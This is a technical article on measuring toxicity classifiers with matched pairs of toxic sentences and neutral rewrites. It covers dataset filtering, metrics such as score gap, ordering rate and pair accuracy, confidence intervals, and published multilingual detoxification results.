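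The team had already excluded hate speech and attacks on social groups, so the dataset mostly covers swearing, frustration and sarcasm. Its most frequent toxic word is the Chinese for "disgusting". This narrow scope makes it easier to hold emotion fixed.

The researchers also asked 17 models to rewrite the sentences under the same kind of instruction, and used a classifier to sort the results into toxic, neutral and polite. GPT-4o did best, with 67% neutral, 15% polite and 18% still toxic. Llama 3 8B had the highest share of polite rewrites, 22%. OpenAI's o1 had the lowest, 5%, but 39% of its rewrites were still toxic. The prompt warned against excessive politeness, and all but one model failed more often by leaving a sentence toxic than by making it too polite.

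These percentages are uncertain because the team trained the sorting classifier on ToxiRewriteCN, so it may favour rewrites that resemble the dataset's neutral sentences. A small preference test gives more direct evidence that tone matters. Annotators compared a rewrite that kept the emotion with a polite one for each of 100 items, and judged the emotional rewrite closer to the writer's intent in 79. Newer models have replaced all 17 models, and their rates of refusal and politeness may differ.

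### Human and machine edits compared

*People Make Better Edits* (2023) compared edits by people with edits by language models, including Polyjuice, a version of GPT-2 adapted for editing sentences, and Flan-T5, an open Google model. It measured the size of each edit in tokens and the similarity of the result to the original. The paper used label-flipping pairs rather than matched pairs, but it shows how differently people and early models approached the same instruction.

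| Editor | Tokens changed: sexism | Tokens changed: hate speech | Similarity: sexism | Similarity: hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.42 | 6.68 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Polyjuice | 1.71 | 1.67 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Flan-T5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| ChatGPT | 11.64 | 14.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Polyjuice made the smallest edits, and ChatGPT made the largest and moved furthest from the original meaning. But a small edit doesn't help if the sentence is still offensive. Flan-T5 changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "less willing", which is just as sexist. Two of the researchers checked samples from all three systems and found that 57% of the edits for sexism and 70% of those for hate speech had not changed the label. ChatGPT's failure rates were lower, at 14% and 42%.

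The study also trained classifiers on each kind of edit and tested them on data from other sources. Human edits gave the best results for hate speech, and a mixture of human and machine edits worked best for sexism. Classifiers trained on ChatGPT's edits came fairly close to the best results, while those trained on edits from Polyjuice or Flan-T5 did poorly.

The 2025 studies compared human and model rewrites indirectly, by training detoxification models on each and measuring those models' output. The English figures come from Yuan and colleagues, and those for other languages come from Moskovskiy and colleagues, who used 400 pairs per language from each source.

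| Language | Style accuracy: human pairs | Style accuracy: model pairs | Similarity: human pairs | Similarity: model pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| German | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Spanish | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o mini's rewrites are about as good as human ones, partly because fluency rose from 0.71 to 0.91. But for a matched pair, the fall in similarity from 0.85 to 0.70 matters more. Similarity did not fall like this in the other three languages, perhaps because Moskovskiy and colleagues chose rewrites from several candidates based on similarity.

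Their style accuracy results also call for some caution, because the classifier that measured it for these three languages had helped select the model-written pairs. The overall scores are inconsistent too. For Russian, one table gives 0.434 for human pairs and 0.478 for model pairs, while another gives 0.472 and 0.475, which are nearly equal.

According to *Text Detoxification* (2025), language models often restructure the whole input, making needless changes and losing some meaning. *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (2026), however, compared localised edits with broader rewrites on 60 pairs and found that people preferred the broader rewrites overall. A dataset built to please readers may therefore be worse for testing classifiers, because each additional change is another possible cause of the gap between the two sentences' scores.

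### Why a classifier should not filter its own test

Filtering rewrites with a toxicity classifier makes the pairs unfit to test that same classifier, because the filter discards the neutral rewrites that the classifier wrongly labels toxic. Filtering is still reasonable when the goal is to train a model that writes clean text.

Suppose people have written 100 neutral rewrites, all inoffensive, and a classifier scores 20 of them above its threshold because of their topic. A filter that keeps only rewrites below the threshold discards those 20, so the classifier raises no false alarms when researchers test it on the other 80. If it had wrongly flagged 60 of the 100, it would still raise no false alarms on the remaining 40.

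The rule in *SynthDetoxM* has an even stronger effect. It keeps a pair only if the toxicity score falls by at least half, so the filtering classifier scores the toxic sentence in every surviving pair at least twice as high as the neutral one and cannot put any of these pairs in the wrong order. Ranking the candidates by style accuracy adds to the problem by favouring whichever wording the classifier scores lowest.

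Two human-written Russian pairs that Moskovskiy and colleagues used as examples in their prompts show what such a filter can remove. The neutral half of one says, roughly, that you will get nothing whether you pray or not. Perspective scored the toxic half 0.757 and the neutral half 0.156, but the team's own classifier, built on the XLM-R language model, scored them 1.000 and 0.998. In the other pair, a call to impale someone's husband becomes a call to punish him severely. Perspective's score fell from 0.553 to 0.029, and the XLM-R classifier's from 0.999 to 0.988. Under the halving rule, a filter would keep both pairs if it used Perspective's scores and reject both if it used the XLM-R classifier's. The call to punish the husband is arguably still hostile, but the XLM-R classifier's high score for the neutral sentence about prayer looks like a clear false positive, and a test of that classifier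 should include it.

Filtering with one classifier and testing another is better but doesn't fully solve the problem. Two classifiers trained on the same Jigsaw comments probably share many false alarms, so a filter based on one would hide some of the other's errors. For French, *SynthDetoxM* used Perspective both to filter the pairs, because the team's own classifier did not support the language, and to describe the result. The average toxicity score was 0.42 for the toxic halves and 0.09 for the neutral ones, but this gap is little evidence of how well Perspective handles French.

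The same objection applies to prompted language models. GPT-4o mini both wrote the neutral halves of ParaDeHate and judged whether they were toxic, so the dataset cannot fairly test GPT-4o mini as a toxicity classifier. PARATOX avoids this problem because it does not filter by toxicity score, but it therefore also lacks a systematic check that the polite halves are inoffensive.

It is safer to use software only to remove refusals, blanks and unchanged copies, and to have people judge the remaining neutral halves without seeing any scores. If researchers have already filtered their rewrites with a classifier but kept the discarded ones, people can still judge those, and any that are inoffensive should go back in the test set.

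## How pair scores are turned into a measurement

The usual summaries of a classifier's scores on matched pairs are the mean score gap, the ordering rate and pair accuracy. These can give completely different results. For example, a classifier that responds mainly to topic can have a perfect ordering rate and a pair accuracy of zero.

### Gap, order and accuracy

Let $t_i$ be the toxicity score of the toxic half of pair $i$, $u_i$ the score of the neutral half, and $n$ the number of pairs. The mean score gap is

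$$\text{mean score gap}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(t_i-u_i).$$

The mean difference uses the size of every gap, but very different results can have the same mean. A classifier with a gap of 0.4 on every pair and one with a gap of 0.8 on half the pairs and 0 on the rest both average 0.4, although the second doesn't respond to the offensive wording in half the pairs. The mean also depends on how the developer scaled the scores. A normalisation like the one Jigsaw applied to Perspective stretches some gaps and shrinks others, so a gap of 0.4 on Perspective is not equivalent to a gap of 0.4 on Detoxify.

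The ordering rate avoids the problem of scale:

$$\text{ordering rate}=\frac{\text{number of pairs with }t_i>u_i}{n}.$$

One measure is the share of pairs in which the toxic sentence scores higher than its neutral match. It needs no threshold, and rescaling the scores doesn't change it as long as higher scores stay higher. If ties count as half, a classifier that guesses at random gets 50% on average. The drawback is that a gap of 0.001 between the two scores counts as much as a gap of 0.8.

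Jigsaw has also asked people to compare comments in this way, in a task described in *Which one is more toxic?* (2022). Expert raters saw two comments and marked the more harmful one, and the majority decided the label. Neither comment was a rewrite of the other, so a classifier could agree with the raters partly because of topic, which cannot help it choose between the two sentences in a matched pair.

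Pair accuracy depends on a threshold, $\tau$:

$$\text{pair accuracy}=\frac{\text{number of pairs with }t_i>\tau\ge u_i}{n}.$$

Gardner and colleagues defined the general version of this measure, contrast consistency, in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020). A model gets credit only if it labels every example in a set of close variants correctly. Of the three summaries, pair accuracy is the closest to practice, because moderators act on labels. But at a threshold of 0.5, it counts scores of 0.51 and 0.49 as a success and scores of 0.49 and 0.01 as a failure. It also changes with the threshold, and researchers use different ones. Yue used 0.6 for two Detoxify models and 0.5 for two other open classifiers, so a pair with scores of 0.55 and 0.20 would fail with the first two and pass with the others.

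A classifier fails a pair when it flags both sentences, clears both, or flags only the neutral one. Pair accuracy alone does not distinguish these failures, so classifiers with opposite faults can get similar scores. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) reports an example from a test of the same form, in which each pair consisted of a computer function with a security flaw and its repaired version. GPT-5.2 got 11% of 1,000 pairs right and Qwen3-Coder got 10%, but GPT-5.2 flagged both functions in 82% of pairs, while Qwen3-Coder cleared both in 45%.

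Cichoń and Dmitruk also subtract the share of reversed pairs from the share of correct ones. A model that flags each function at random with probability $p$ gets $p(1-p)$ of the pairs right and reverses the same share, so its net score is zero for any $p$. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got 20.7% of pairs right and reversed 11.2%, for a net score of 9.5 points. Claude Opus 4.8 got fewer right, 17.7%, but reversed only 1.9%, for a net score of 15.8 points.

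### Separating wording from topic

These summaries compare sentences on the same topic, so they do not measure how much the topic changes the score. Measuring that requires an offensive and a neutral sentence on each of at least two topics. One could write "The new offside rule is idiotic garbage" and "The new offside rule is badly planned", then replace "offside rule" with "visa rule" in both. This gives four sentences in a two-by-two design.

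Let $F$ and $I$ stand for football and immigration, with $+$ for offensive wording and $-$ for neutral wording. The wording effect is the mean difference within topics:

$$\text{wording effect}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(s_{F+}-s_{F-})+(s_{I+}-s_{I-})\right].$$

The topic effect is the mean difference between topics at the same wording:

$$\text{topic effect}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(s_{I+}-s_{F+})+(s_{I-}-s_{F-})\right].$$

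The table shows invented scores for two classifiers.

| | Classifier W | Classifier T |
|---|---|---|
| Football, offensive | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Football, neutral | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Immigration, offensive | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Immigration, neutral | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Wording effect | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Topic effect | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| Ordering rate | 100% | 100% |
| Pair accuracy at 0.5 | 100% | 0% |

For W, offensive wording adds 0.85 to the score in both topics (0.90 − 0.05 in football and 0.92 − 0.07 in immigration), while changing the topic from football to immigration adds only 0.02. For T, offensive wording adds 0.10 in either topic, and the same change of topic adds 0.55. Both classifiers score the toxic sentence above the neutral one in every pair. At a threshold of 0.5, W labels all four sentences correctly, but T labels both football sentences neutral and both immigration sentences toxic.

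No single threshold lets T classify both pairs correctly. The football pair needs a threshold between 0.25 and 0.35, and the immigration pair needs one between 0.80 and 0.90. This is because T scores the neutral immigration sentence (0.80) higher than the football insult (0.35). The ordering rate does not reflect this mistake because it compares sentences only within pairs.

An early version of Perspective behaved much like T. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) tested it on 77,000 template sentences, half of them toxic, that contained identity terms. The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Among sentences with the word "homosexual", the AUC was 0.98, so the classifier separated toxic from harmless sentences well within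 that group. Comparing harmless sentences containing "homosexual" with toxic sentences about other groups gave an AUC of 0.43, which is worse than guessing and means that the classifier tended to score the harmless sentences higher.

In a later version, the AUC for the comparison across groups rose to 0.91. Borkan and colleagues also measured how often harmless sentences with the word outscored other harmless sentences, on a scale where 0 means no tendency and 0.5 means always. That figure fell only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.45. The topic effect therefore remained, though it had become small enough to avoid most ordering mistakes.

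The two-by-two design works only if the wording is equally offensive in both topics. An insult aimed at a rule is milder than the same insult aimed at immigrants, so a careless change of topic adds offence too. People should therefore rate the sentences for offence before anyone interprets the topic effect. Existing datasets such as ParaDetox can be used to measure the wording effect, but they don't repeat the same sentence frame across topics. The introductions that Wang and colleagues added to harmless comments cover only the neutral wording.

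Averaging can also hide a difference between topics. Suppose a third classifier scores the toxic and neutral football sentences 0.90 and 0.05, and the toxic and neutral immigration sentences 0.98 and 0.90. The wording effect is (0.85 + 0.08)/2 = 0.465, and the topic effect is also 0.465. Neither average shows that insults raise the score by 0.85 in football but only 0.08 in immigration. It is better to report the gap for each topic as well as the average.

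### Scores close to 0 or 1

The third classifier's gap on immigration may be small because the classifier is less sensitive to insults on that topic, or because its score was already 0.90 and had little room to rise.

Very different texts can receive nearly identical scores at the top of the scale. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) used Detoxify to score text that open language models had written, and published three texts with scores of 0.9951, 0.9956 and 0.9978. One was a fictional murder threat, one was a football fan's rant and one described passengers shouting at a driver. All three contain heavy swearing but are otherwise very different.

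The crowding comes from the last step of the calculation. Detoxify first computes a number $\ell$ that can take any value, then squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\ell}}.$$

Reversing this step gives the log-odds of the score:

$$\ell=\log\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

Adding 1 to $\ell$ moves the score a lot near the middle of the score's range but very little near the ends. The next table shows how the score changes if offensive wording always adds 2 to $\ell$.

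| Neutral half | Toxic half | Score gap | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.993 | 0.043 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.9986 | 0.009 | 2 |

The insult has the same effect inside the classifier each time, but the score gap in the second row is more than forty times the gap in the last. Log-odds correct for this, which helps researchers compare topics with different starting scores. For the third classifier, the log-odds gap is 5.1 in football and 1.7 in immigration. Offence still has less effect in immigration, but the ratio is about three to one in log-odds, compared with more than ten to one in scores.

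The choice of scale can also create a difference between topics. Classifier T has a score gap of 0.10 in both topics, but its log-odds gaps are 0.48 for football and 0.81 for immigration. On both scales, W responds more to wording and T more to topic. In log-odds, W has a wording effect of 5.09 and a topic effect of 0.30, while T has a wording effect of 0.65 and a topic effect of 2.65.

*The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) reports toxicity scores that were 0.64 higher in log-odds for a non-political topic than for a political one, or about 1.9 times the odds. After the researchers replaced topic keywords with neutral paraphrases, the difference fell to 0.08, or about 1.08 times the odds. Most of the apparent topic effect therefore came from a few words. One of these was "stupid", which is also an ordinary insult, so the comparison can't separate topic from wording as cleanly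 as a two-by-two design would.

Log-odds are a poor choice when both sentences in a pair score near 0. A rise from 0.001 to 0.003 is as large in log-odds as a rise from 0.25 to 0.50, but no moderator would care about it. Zhou, who recommends log-odds for classifiers like Detoxify, treats a log-odds shift of 0.10 as negligible because it moves a score near the bottom of the scale only from 0.003 to 0.0033. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 have no finite log-odds.

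The formula also has no clear meaning for a number that a prompted language model simply writes down. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) asked four models for a label and a confidence between 0 and 1. One of them, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, stated a confidence of at least 0.9 in 84% of its errors. For models like this, the ordering rate is safer, and it is the same on either scale.

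### Confidence intervals

A different sample of sentences would have produced a somewhat different result, and the bootstrap estimates how different. A program draws $n$ pairs at random from the original $n$, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some pairs appear several times and others not at all. It calculates the summary for this new sample and repeats the process many times. Wang and Song used 2,000 repetitions and took the range that contained the middle 95% of results.

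The program should draw whole pairs and keep their halves together. In the example, T has a gap of 0.10 in both pairs, so every resample gives a mean gap of 0.10. If the program drew toxic and neutral halves separately, it could combine the football insult (0.35) with the neutral immigration sentence (0.80) and get a gap of −0.45. That variation is due to topic, which the pairs were meant to remove. The general formula is

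$$\operatorname{Var}(t-u)=\operatorname{Var}(t)+\operatorname{Var}(u)-2\operatorname{Cov}(t,u).$$

The more closely the two halves' scores rise and fall together, the larger the last term and the narrower the interval. If they vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, keeping them together halves the variance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the same calculation for comparing two models on the same questions. (Miller's worked example gives a saving of a third, but the paper's own formula gives a half.)

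Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average over many questions, where the standard error is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by $\sqrt{n}$. The bootstrap is more useful for medians or for the ratio of a wording effect to a topic effect. It fails when a classifier orders every pair correctly, because every resample then has an ordering rate of 100% and the interval has no width. With 100 pairs, a perfect ordering rate is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

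Even the pairs are not always independent, because many toxic sentences in ParaDetox have more than one rewrite and so appear in several pairs. If Detoxify gives one of those sentences an unusually low score, all of its pairs have small gaps. The remedy is to resample toxic sentences, keeping all their rewrites with them. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers this method, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses it for paraphrases of the same question.

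Ignoring such groups can make a result look far more precise than it is. Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, and 1.9 times the naive one on maths problems translated into several languages. Matched pairs translated into several languages are grouped in the same way as those maths problems.

In a two-by-two design, the program should resample sentence frames, keeping the four versions of each frame together. This shows how much the result depends on the choice of frames, but not whether football and immigration are typical topics. To generalise about topics, researchers need to include many topics and resample them too.

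When two classifiers score the same pairs, it is best to subtract one classifier's result from the other's for each pair before resampling. Cichoń and Dmitruk did this for models ranked next to each other on six sets of code pairs, and only 3 of the 36 differences had intervals that excluded zero. Most of the sets had 200 pairs, which gave intervals of about five percentage points either side of each model's pair accuracy.

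### Does pair accuracy add anything?

Let $a_t$ be a classifier's accuracy on the toxic halves and $a_u$ its accuracy on the neutral halves. If its errors on the two were independent, pair accuracy would be the product $a_t a_u$, which we could calculate without knowing which sentences were paired.

Wang and Song tested this independence baseline by having the four models classify 2,438 pairs of film reviews. In each pair, a crowd worker had made small edits to turn a positive review negative or the reverse. DeepSeek Flash classified 95.5% of the original reviews and 92.0% of the edited ones correctly. Multiplying those two accuracies gives 0.879, and the model's observed pair accuracy was 0.877. The observed figure was within 0.008 of the product for every model and type of pair in the study, which also included pairs from the hate speech test HateCheck. Wang and Song conclude that pair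 accuracy mostly restates the accuracy on each half.

They found more information in $\varphi$, the correlation between errors on the two halves of a pair. It is 1 if the errors always occur together, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if an error on one half makes an error on the other less likely. The exact relation to pair accuracy is

$$\text{pair accuracy}=a_ta_u+\varphi\sqrt{a_t(1-a_t)\,a_u(1-a_u)}.$$

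On the film reviews, $\varphi$ stayed within 0.10 of zero. But on HateCheck pairs that match a statement with a version in altered spelling, it was 0.55 for the model Hy4 Preview, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.72. When Hy4 got the ordinary version wrong, it tended to get the altered one wrong too, which suggests that it consistently misjudges certain statements rather than making scattered mistakes. Pair accuracy was still only 0.007 above the product, because Hy4 made so few errors on these pairs that the square root was tiny.

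Arithmetic also partly explains the close match in the first example. With accuracies of 95.5% and 92.0%, pair accuracy must be between 0.875 and 0.920, so it could not have differed from the product of the two accuracies by more than about 0.04. The result of 0.877 is very near the lower limit.

Johnson and Marasović (2023) had already made a similar point about limits in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*. Their term for pair accuracy is "consistency". If a model's accuracy over all sentences is $\alpha$, its pair accuracy must lie between $2\alpha-1$ (or zero, if that is negative) and $\alpha$. At 90% accuracy the range is 80% to 90%, and at 60% it is 20% to 60%.

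Their response was to keep the measure and add context. They ask how often a model with the same number of correct answers, scattered at random over the pairs, would have a pair accuracy no higher than the observed one. If $a$ of the $2n$ answers are correct, the probability that exactly $c$ pairs are fully correct is

$$P(c\mid a)=\frac{\binom{n}{c}\binom{n-c}{a-2c}2^{a-2c}}{\binom{2n}{a}}.$$

The first term in the numerator counts the ways to choose the $c$ correct pairs. The second counts the ways to choose which other pairs get one correct answer each, and the power of 2 allows that answer to be on either half. Relative consistency, as Johnson and Marasović call it, is the sum of the probabilities from the lowest possible value up to the observed $c$.

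Relative consistency can separate models that pair accuracy alone does not. In earlier research, a grammar parser had an accuracy of 55.3% and a consistency of 17.3%, and a reading comprehension model had 40.1% and 17.6%. The reading model's relative consistency is 97.8%, while the parser's is close to 0%, which means that an equally accurate model with random errors would almost always be more consistent than the parser.

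For toxicity classifiers, though, relative consistency can mislead because it ignores which halves the errors are on. Suppose a classifier flags every toxic half and 60% of the neutral ones. Its overall accuracy is 70%, and its pair accuracy is 40%, the lowest possible at that overall accuracy, so its relative consistency is very low. Yet its pair accuracy equals the product of its accuracies on the two halves (1.00 × 0.40), and all its errors come from flagging too much. Wang and Song's baseline accounts for which halves the errors are on, so it is the better reference when a classifier makes more errors on one half than the other.

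Their conclusion that pair accuracy is redundant should not be extended to weak classifiers. In the code study, Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 71.0% of the flawed functions and cleared 44.8% of the repaired ones. If these results were independent, pair accuracy would be 0.318, but it was only 0.177, which gives a $\varphi$ of about −0.6. Of the 68 models that Cichoń and Dmitruk tested, 64 gave both functions in a pair the same verdict more often than independence predicts. Classifier T is the extreme case, with 50% accuracy on each half and a pair accuracy of 0, where independence predicts 0.25.

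If the text that both halves share determines the label, the classifier gives both halves the same label and gets one of them wrong, which makes the correlation negative. A clearly negative $\varphi$ on matched pairs therefore suggests that the classifier relies on topic or something else the halves share. For control pairs whose halves should get the same label, such as Hy4's spelling variants, a consistent weakness produces a positive correlation instead.

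### What pairs are still good for

Matched pairs would be useful even if pair accuracy always equalled the product, because they balance the topics in the test. A classifier that uses only topic gives both halves of a pair the same label, so its accuracies on toxic and neutral halves average 50%. An average well above 50% on matched pairs therefore can't come from topic alone. On ordinary comments, a classifier that uses only topic can do much better. In the Wikipedia data that Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko analysed, flagging every comment outside the topics about Wikipedia business would give an average of 70%.

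Pairs also show when a difference between two sentences changes a classifier's score but not its verdict. T fails both pairs at a threshold of 0.5, but its gap of 0.10 shows that the insult raises the score. Cichoń and Dmitruk found something similar inside language models. They trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations, and on pairs of similar length it typically ranked the flawed function above the repaired one 78% of the time. When they ranked the pairs by the models' own verdicts instead, which they did for six models, the figure was 50% to 57%.

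If the ordering rate is high but pair accuracy is low, a developer may get better results by setting a separate threshold for each topic, such as 0.3 for football and 0.85 for immigration in T's case. If the ordering rate within each topic is near 50%, changing thresholds will not help, and the classifier needs different training.

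## Score gaps found so far

Papers about detoxification systems already contain results of this test, but don't present them as a test of the classifier. Their main results table gives the style accuracy (STA) of each system's output, and usually has two extra rows. The "Human References" row gives the STA of the rewrites that people wrote, which are the neutral halves of the pairs. The "Duplicate" row gives the STA of the unchanged inputs, which are the toxic halves. STA is higher for less toxic text, so a good classifier gives a value near 1 for the human rewrites and near 0 for the toxic sentences.

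### The first English result

In *ParaDetox*, Logacheva and colleagues reported an STA (the share of sentences the classifier labelled non-toxic) of 0.96 for the neutral halves of 671 test pairs and 0.02 for the toxic halves. The classifier was therefore wrong on 4% of the neutral halves and 2% of the toxic ones. It got both halves right in 94% to 96% of pairs, depending on how often the two errors fell in the same pair.

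The 2% is weaker evidence than the 96%. The classifier that selected the toxic sentences and the one that measured STA were trained on different halves of the Jigsaw data, so they were likely to agree. No classifier filtered the neutral sentences. The researchers also checked the test pairs by hand and removed rewrites that were still toxic.

### Nine languages

Dementieva and colleagues published the same two rows for nine languages in December 2024, with 600 test pairs per language. Their classifier was a version of the multilingual model XLM-R that they trained on 2,500 toxic and 2,500 neutral sentences for each language. The training sentences came from the same collections as the toxic halves of the pairs, but excluded those used for the pairs.

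| Language | STA: neutral halves | STA: toxic halves | Mean score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 0.877 | 0.037 | 0.840 |
| Russian | 0.887 | 0.067 | 0.820 |
| English | 0.864 | 0.090 | 0.774 |
| Spanish | 0.875 | 0.139 | 0.736 |
| Amharic | 0.893 | 0.426 | 0.467 |
| German | 0.809 | 0.352 | 0.457 |
| Arabic | 0.795 | 0.388 | 0.407 |
| Hindi | 0.367 | 0.051 | 0.316 |
| Chinese | 0.266 | 0.130 | 0.136 |

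The last column is a mean score gap because STA here averages scores rather than labels. Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025), three of whom had worked on the nine-language study, define this version of STA in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* as the probability of "non-toxic" that the classifier assigns to a text. The numbers also fit that definition. With 600 sentences, a share of labels would be a multiple of 1/600, and no such multiple gives 0.864, 0.139 or 0.809 to three decimal places.

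The English gap of 0.774 is smaller than the 0.94 that the *ParaDetox* figures imply. Some of the difference may come from the measure, because a toxicity score of 0.7 counts as 0.7 in an average but as 1 once a threshold turns it into a label. The two studies also used different classifiers and test sets.

The ordering rate, or the share of pairs in the right order, can't be calculated without the scores of individual sentences. But it must be at least as large as the mean gap, because no gap can be larger than 1 and pairs in the wrong order only lower the mean. The rate is therefore at least 84% in Ukrainian, 77% in English and 14% in Chinese, though the Chinese minimum is too low to tell us much.

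The paper gives no confidence intervals, but with 600 independent pairs, the 95% interval for a mean gap extends at most about 0.08 on either side, however the individual gaps are distributed. Chance could therefore explain the difference between English and Spanish, but not the one between Ukrainian and Chinese.

### Small gaps with different causes

Five of the nine gaps are below 0.5, for two reasons that are easier to see in toxicity scores (1 minus STA).

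In Chinese and Hindi, the classifier gives high scores to both the toxic and the neutral sentences. The toxic sentences average 0.87 in Chinese and 0.95 in Hindi, so the classifier detects the offence. But the neutral sentences average 0.73 and 0.63, both higher than the 0.57 average for toxic sentences in Amharic.

In German, Arabic and Amharic, the neutral sentences score between 0.11 and 0.21, close to the English ones (0.14). The gap between toxic and neutral scores is small because the toxic sentences score only 0.57 to 0.65, which suggests that the classifier misses many of them. A moderator's main problem would therefore be false alarms in Hindi and missed abuse in Amharic.

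Either pattern could come from the sentences rather than the classifier. For example, the German toxic sentences might be mild, or the Chinese neutral sentences might still be offensive. Two other sets of judgments on pairs from the same collections help show whether the sentences or the classifier is responsible.

The first score gap comes from GPT-4, which Dementieva and colleagues asked to rate the toxicity of each sentence in a pair as low, medium or high. It rated all 1,000 pairs in each language, including the 600 in the test.

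The second result comes from human judgments. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which crowd workers compared 100 toxic sentences per language with their rewrites and chose the more offensive text. Choosing the original counted as 1, choosing the rewrite as 0 and choosing "none" as 0.5. The average is therefore an ordering rate, the share of comparisons in which workers judged the original more offensive, with ties counted as half.

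The organisers multiplied the human ordering rate by ratings for meaning and fluency to get a joint score. Neither rating can exceed 1, so the human ordering rate is at least as high as the joint score.

| Language | GPT-4 "high": toxic halves | GPT-4 "high": neutral halves | Joint score from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 61% | 5% | 0.902 |
| Russian | 73% | 9% | 0.797 |
| English | 52% | 6% | 0.885 |
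| Spanish | 35% | 4% | 0.794 |
| Amharic | 55% | 14% | 0.852 |
| German | 70% | 32% | 0.715 |
| Arabic | 65% | 20% | 0.823 |
| Hindi | 76% | 22% | 0.965 |
| Chinese | 45% | 45% | 0.925 |

For German, Arabic and Amharic, the problem seems to be the classifier. GPT-4 rated at least 55% of the toxic halves in these languages as highly toxic and no more than 10% as low in toxicity, so they were not especially mild. It rated them as more toxic than the English toxic halves, which the classifier caught much more reliably.

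The classifier also seems to be at fault in Hindi. People picked the toxic sentence in each pair as more offensive at least 96.5% of the time, and the share of sentences that GPT-4 rated highly toxic fell from 76% to 22% after the rewrite. The classifier still gave the neutral sentences an average score of 0.63.

The competition results also suggest a problem with Hindi. One team, SmurfCat, used the competition's own STA classifier to help choose among its system's candidate rewrites. In Hindi, this system scored 0.355 on the automatic joint score, which included STA, compared with 0.298 for the human rewrites. Human raters gave the system 0.683 and the human rewrites 0.965.

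The Chinese results are harder to interpret. People picked the toxic sentence as the more offensive of the pair at least 92.5% of the time, but GPT-4 rated 45% of both the toxic and the neutral sentences as highly toxic. The share it rated low in toxicity fell from 20% of the toxic sentences to 7% of their neutral rewrites. These figures do not fit the paper's description of reduced toxicity across all languages.

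Part of the disagreement may arise because the crowd workers compared two sentences, while GPT-4 and the classifier judged each sentence separately. A rewrite can be less offensive than the original and still be toxic, so hostility left in the rewrites could explain some of the high scores.

Topic could explain some of them too. The Chinese sentences come from a dataset about sensitive subjects, including gender, race, region and LGBTQ issues, and the human rewrites stay on those subjects. The classifier doesn't flag everything in Chinese, since GPT-4's rewrites of the same toxic sentences got an STA of 0.716. But GPT-4's rewrites were further in meaning from the originals than the human ones (similarity 0.683 versus 0.789), so they may have lost some of the topic as well as the offence.

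The high scores of the toxic halves are also less informative because annotators saw a Chinese sentence only if an earlier classifier, trained on Chinese data, had scored it above 0.978.

GPT-4's ratings are rough evidence. Native speakers and experts who reviewed its output considered its toxicity rankings accurate but noticed that it overreacted to certain keywords. At least one of the published percentages is also wrong, since those for the Ukrainian neutral halves add up to 120%.

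### Fifteen languages in 2025

For the 2025 competition, Dementieva and colleagues again reported results for human rewrites and unchanged copies, but the main tables contain only joint scores, which combine toxicity, similarity of meaning and fluency. The automatic scores came from a retrained XLM-R classifier and two other models. For the judge scores, a Llama 3.1 8B model the organisers had trained on human votes compared each output with the original.

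| Language | Automatic: neutral halves | Automatic: toxic halves | Judge: neutral halves | Judge: toxic halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.742 | 0.461 | 0.742 | 0.380 |
| Arabic | 0.869 | 0.564 | 0.838 | 0.446 |
| Chinese | 0.850 | 0.477 | 0.887 | 0.429 |
| English | 0.822 | 0.353 | 0.846 | 0.370 |
| French | 0.905 | 0.447 | 0.888 | 0.460 |
| German | 0.936 | 0.572 | 0.930 | 0.479 |
| Hebrew | 0.772 | 0.425 | 0.528 | 0.407 |
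| Hindi | 0.841 | 0.417 | 0.807 | 0.432 |
| Hinglish | 0.781 | 0.419 | 0.716 | 0.387 |
| Italian | 0.918 | 0.653 | 0.893 | 0.455 |
| Japanese | 0.884 | 0.440 | 0.904 | 0.442 |
| Russian | 0.867 | 0.424 | 0.783 | 0.450 |
| Spanish | 0.863 | 0.566 | 0.783 | 0.451 |
| Tatar | 0.825 | 0.510 | 0.724 | 0.421 |
| Ukrainian | 0.899 | 0.442 | 0.780 | 0.455 |

Subtracting one column from another does not give a score gap. The organisers had changed the toxicity measure so that an output gets full marks if the classifier finds it no more toxic than the human rewrite. In the "Human References" row, the output is the human rewrite, so it gets full marks whatever the classifier thinks of it. (The competition report requires the output to be less toxic than the rewrite, but Protasov and colleagues also count a tie.)

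The Chinese joint score was 0.850. A joint score can't be higher than any of its parts, so the toxicity part was at least 0.850. A year earlier, the old classifier gave the Chinese neutral halves an average of 0.266. The classifier may have improved with retraining, but the new rule is enough to explain the increase.

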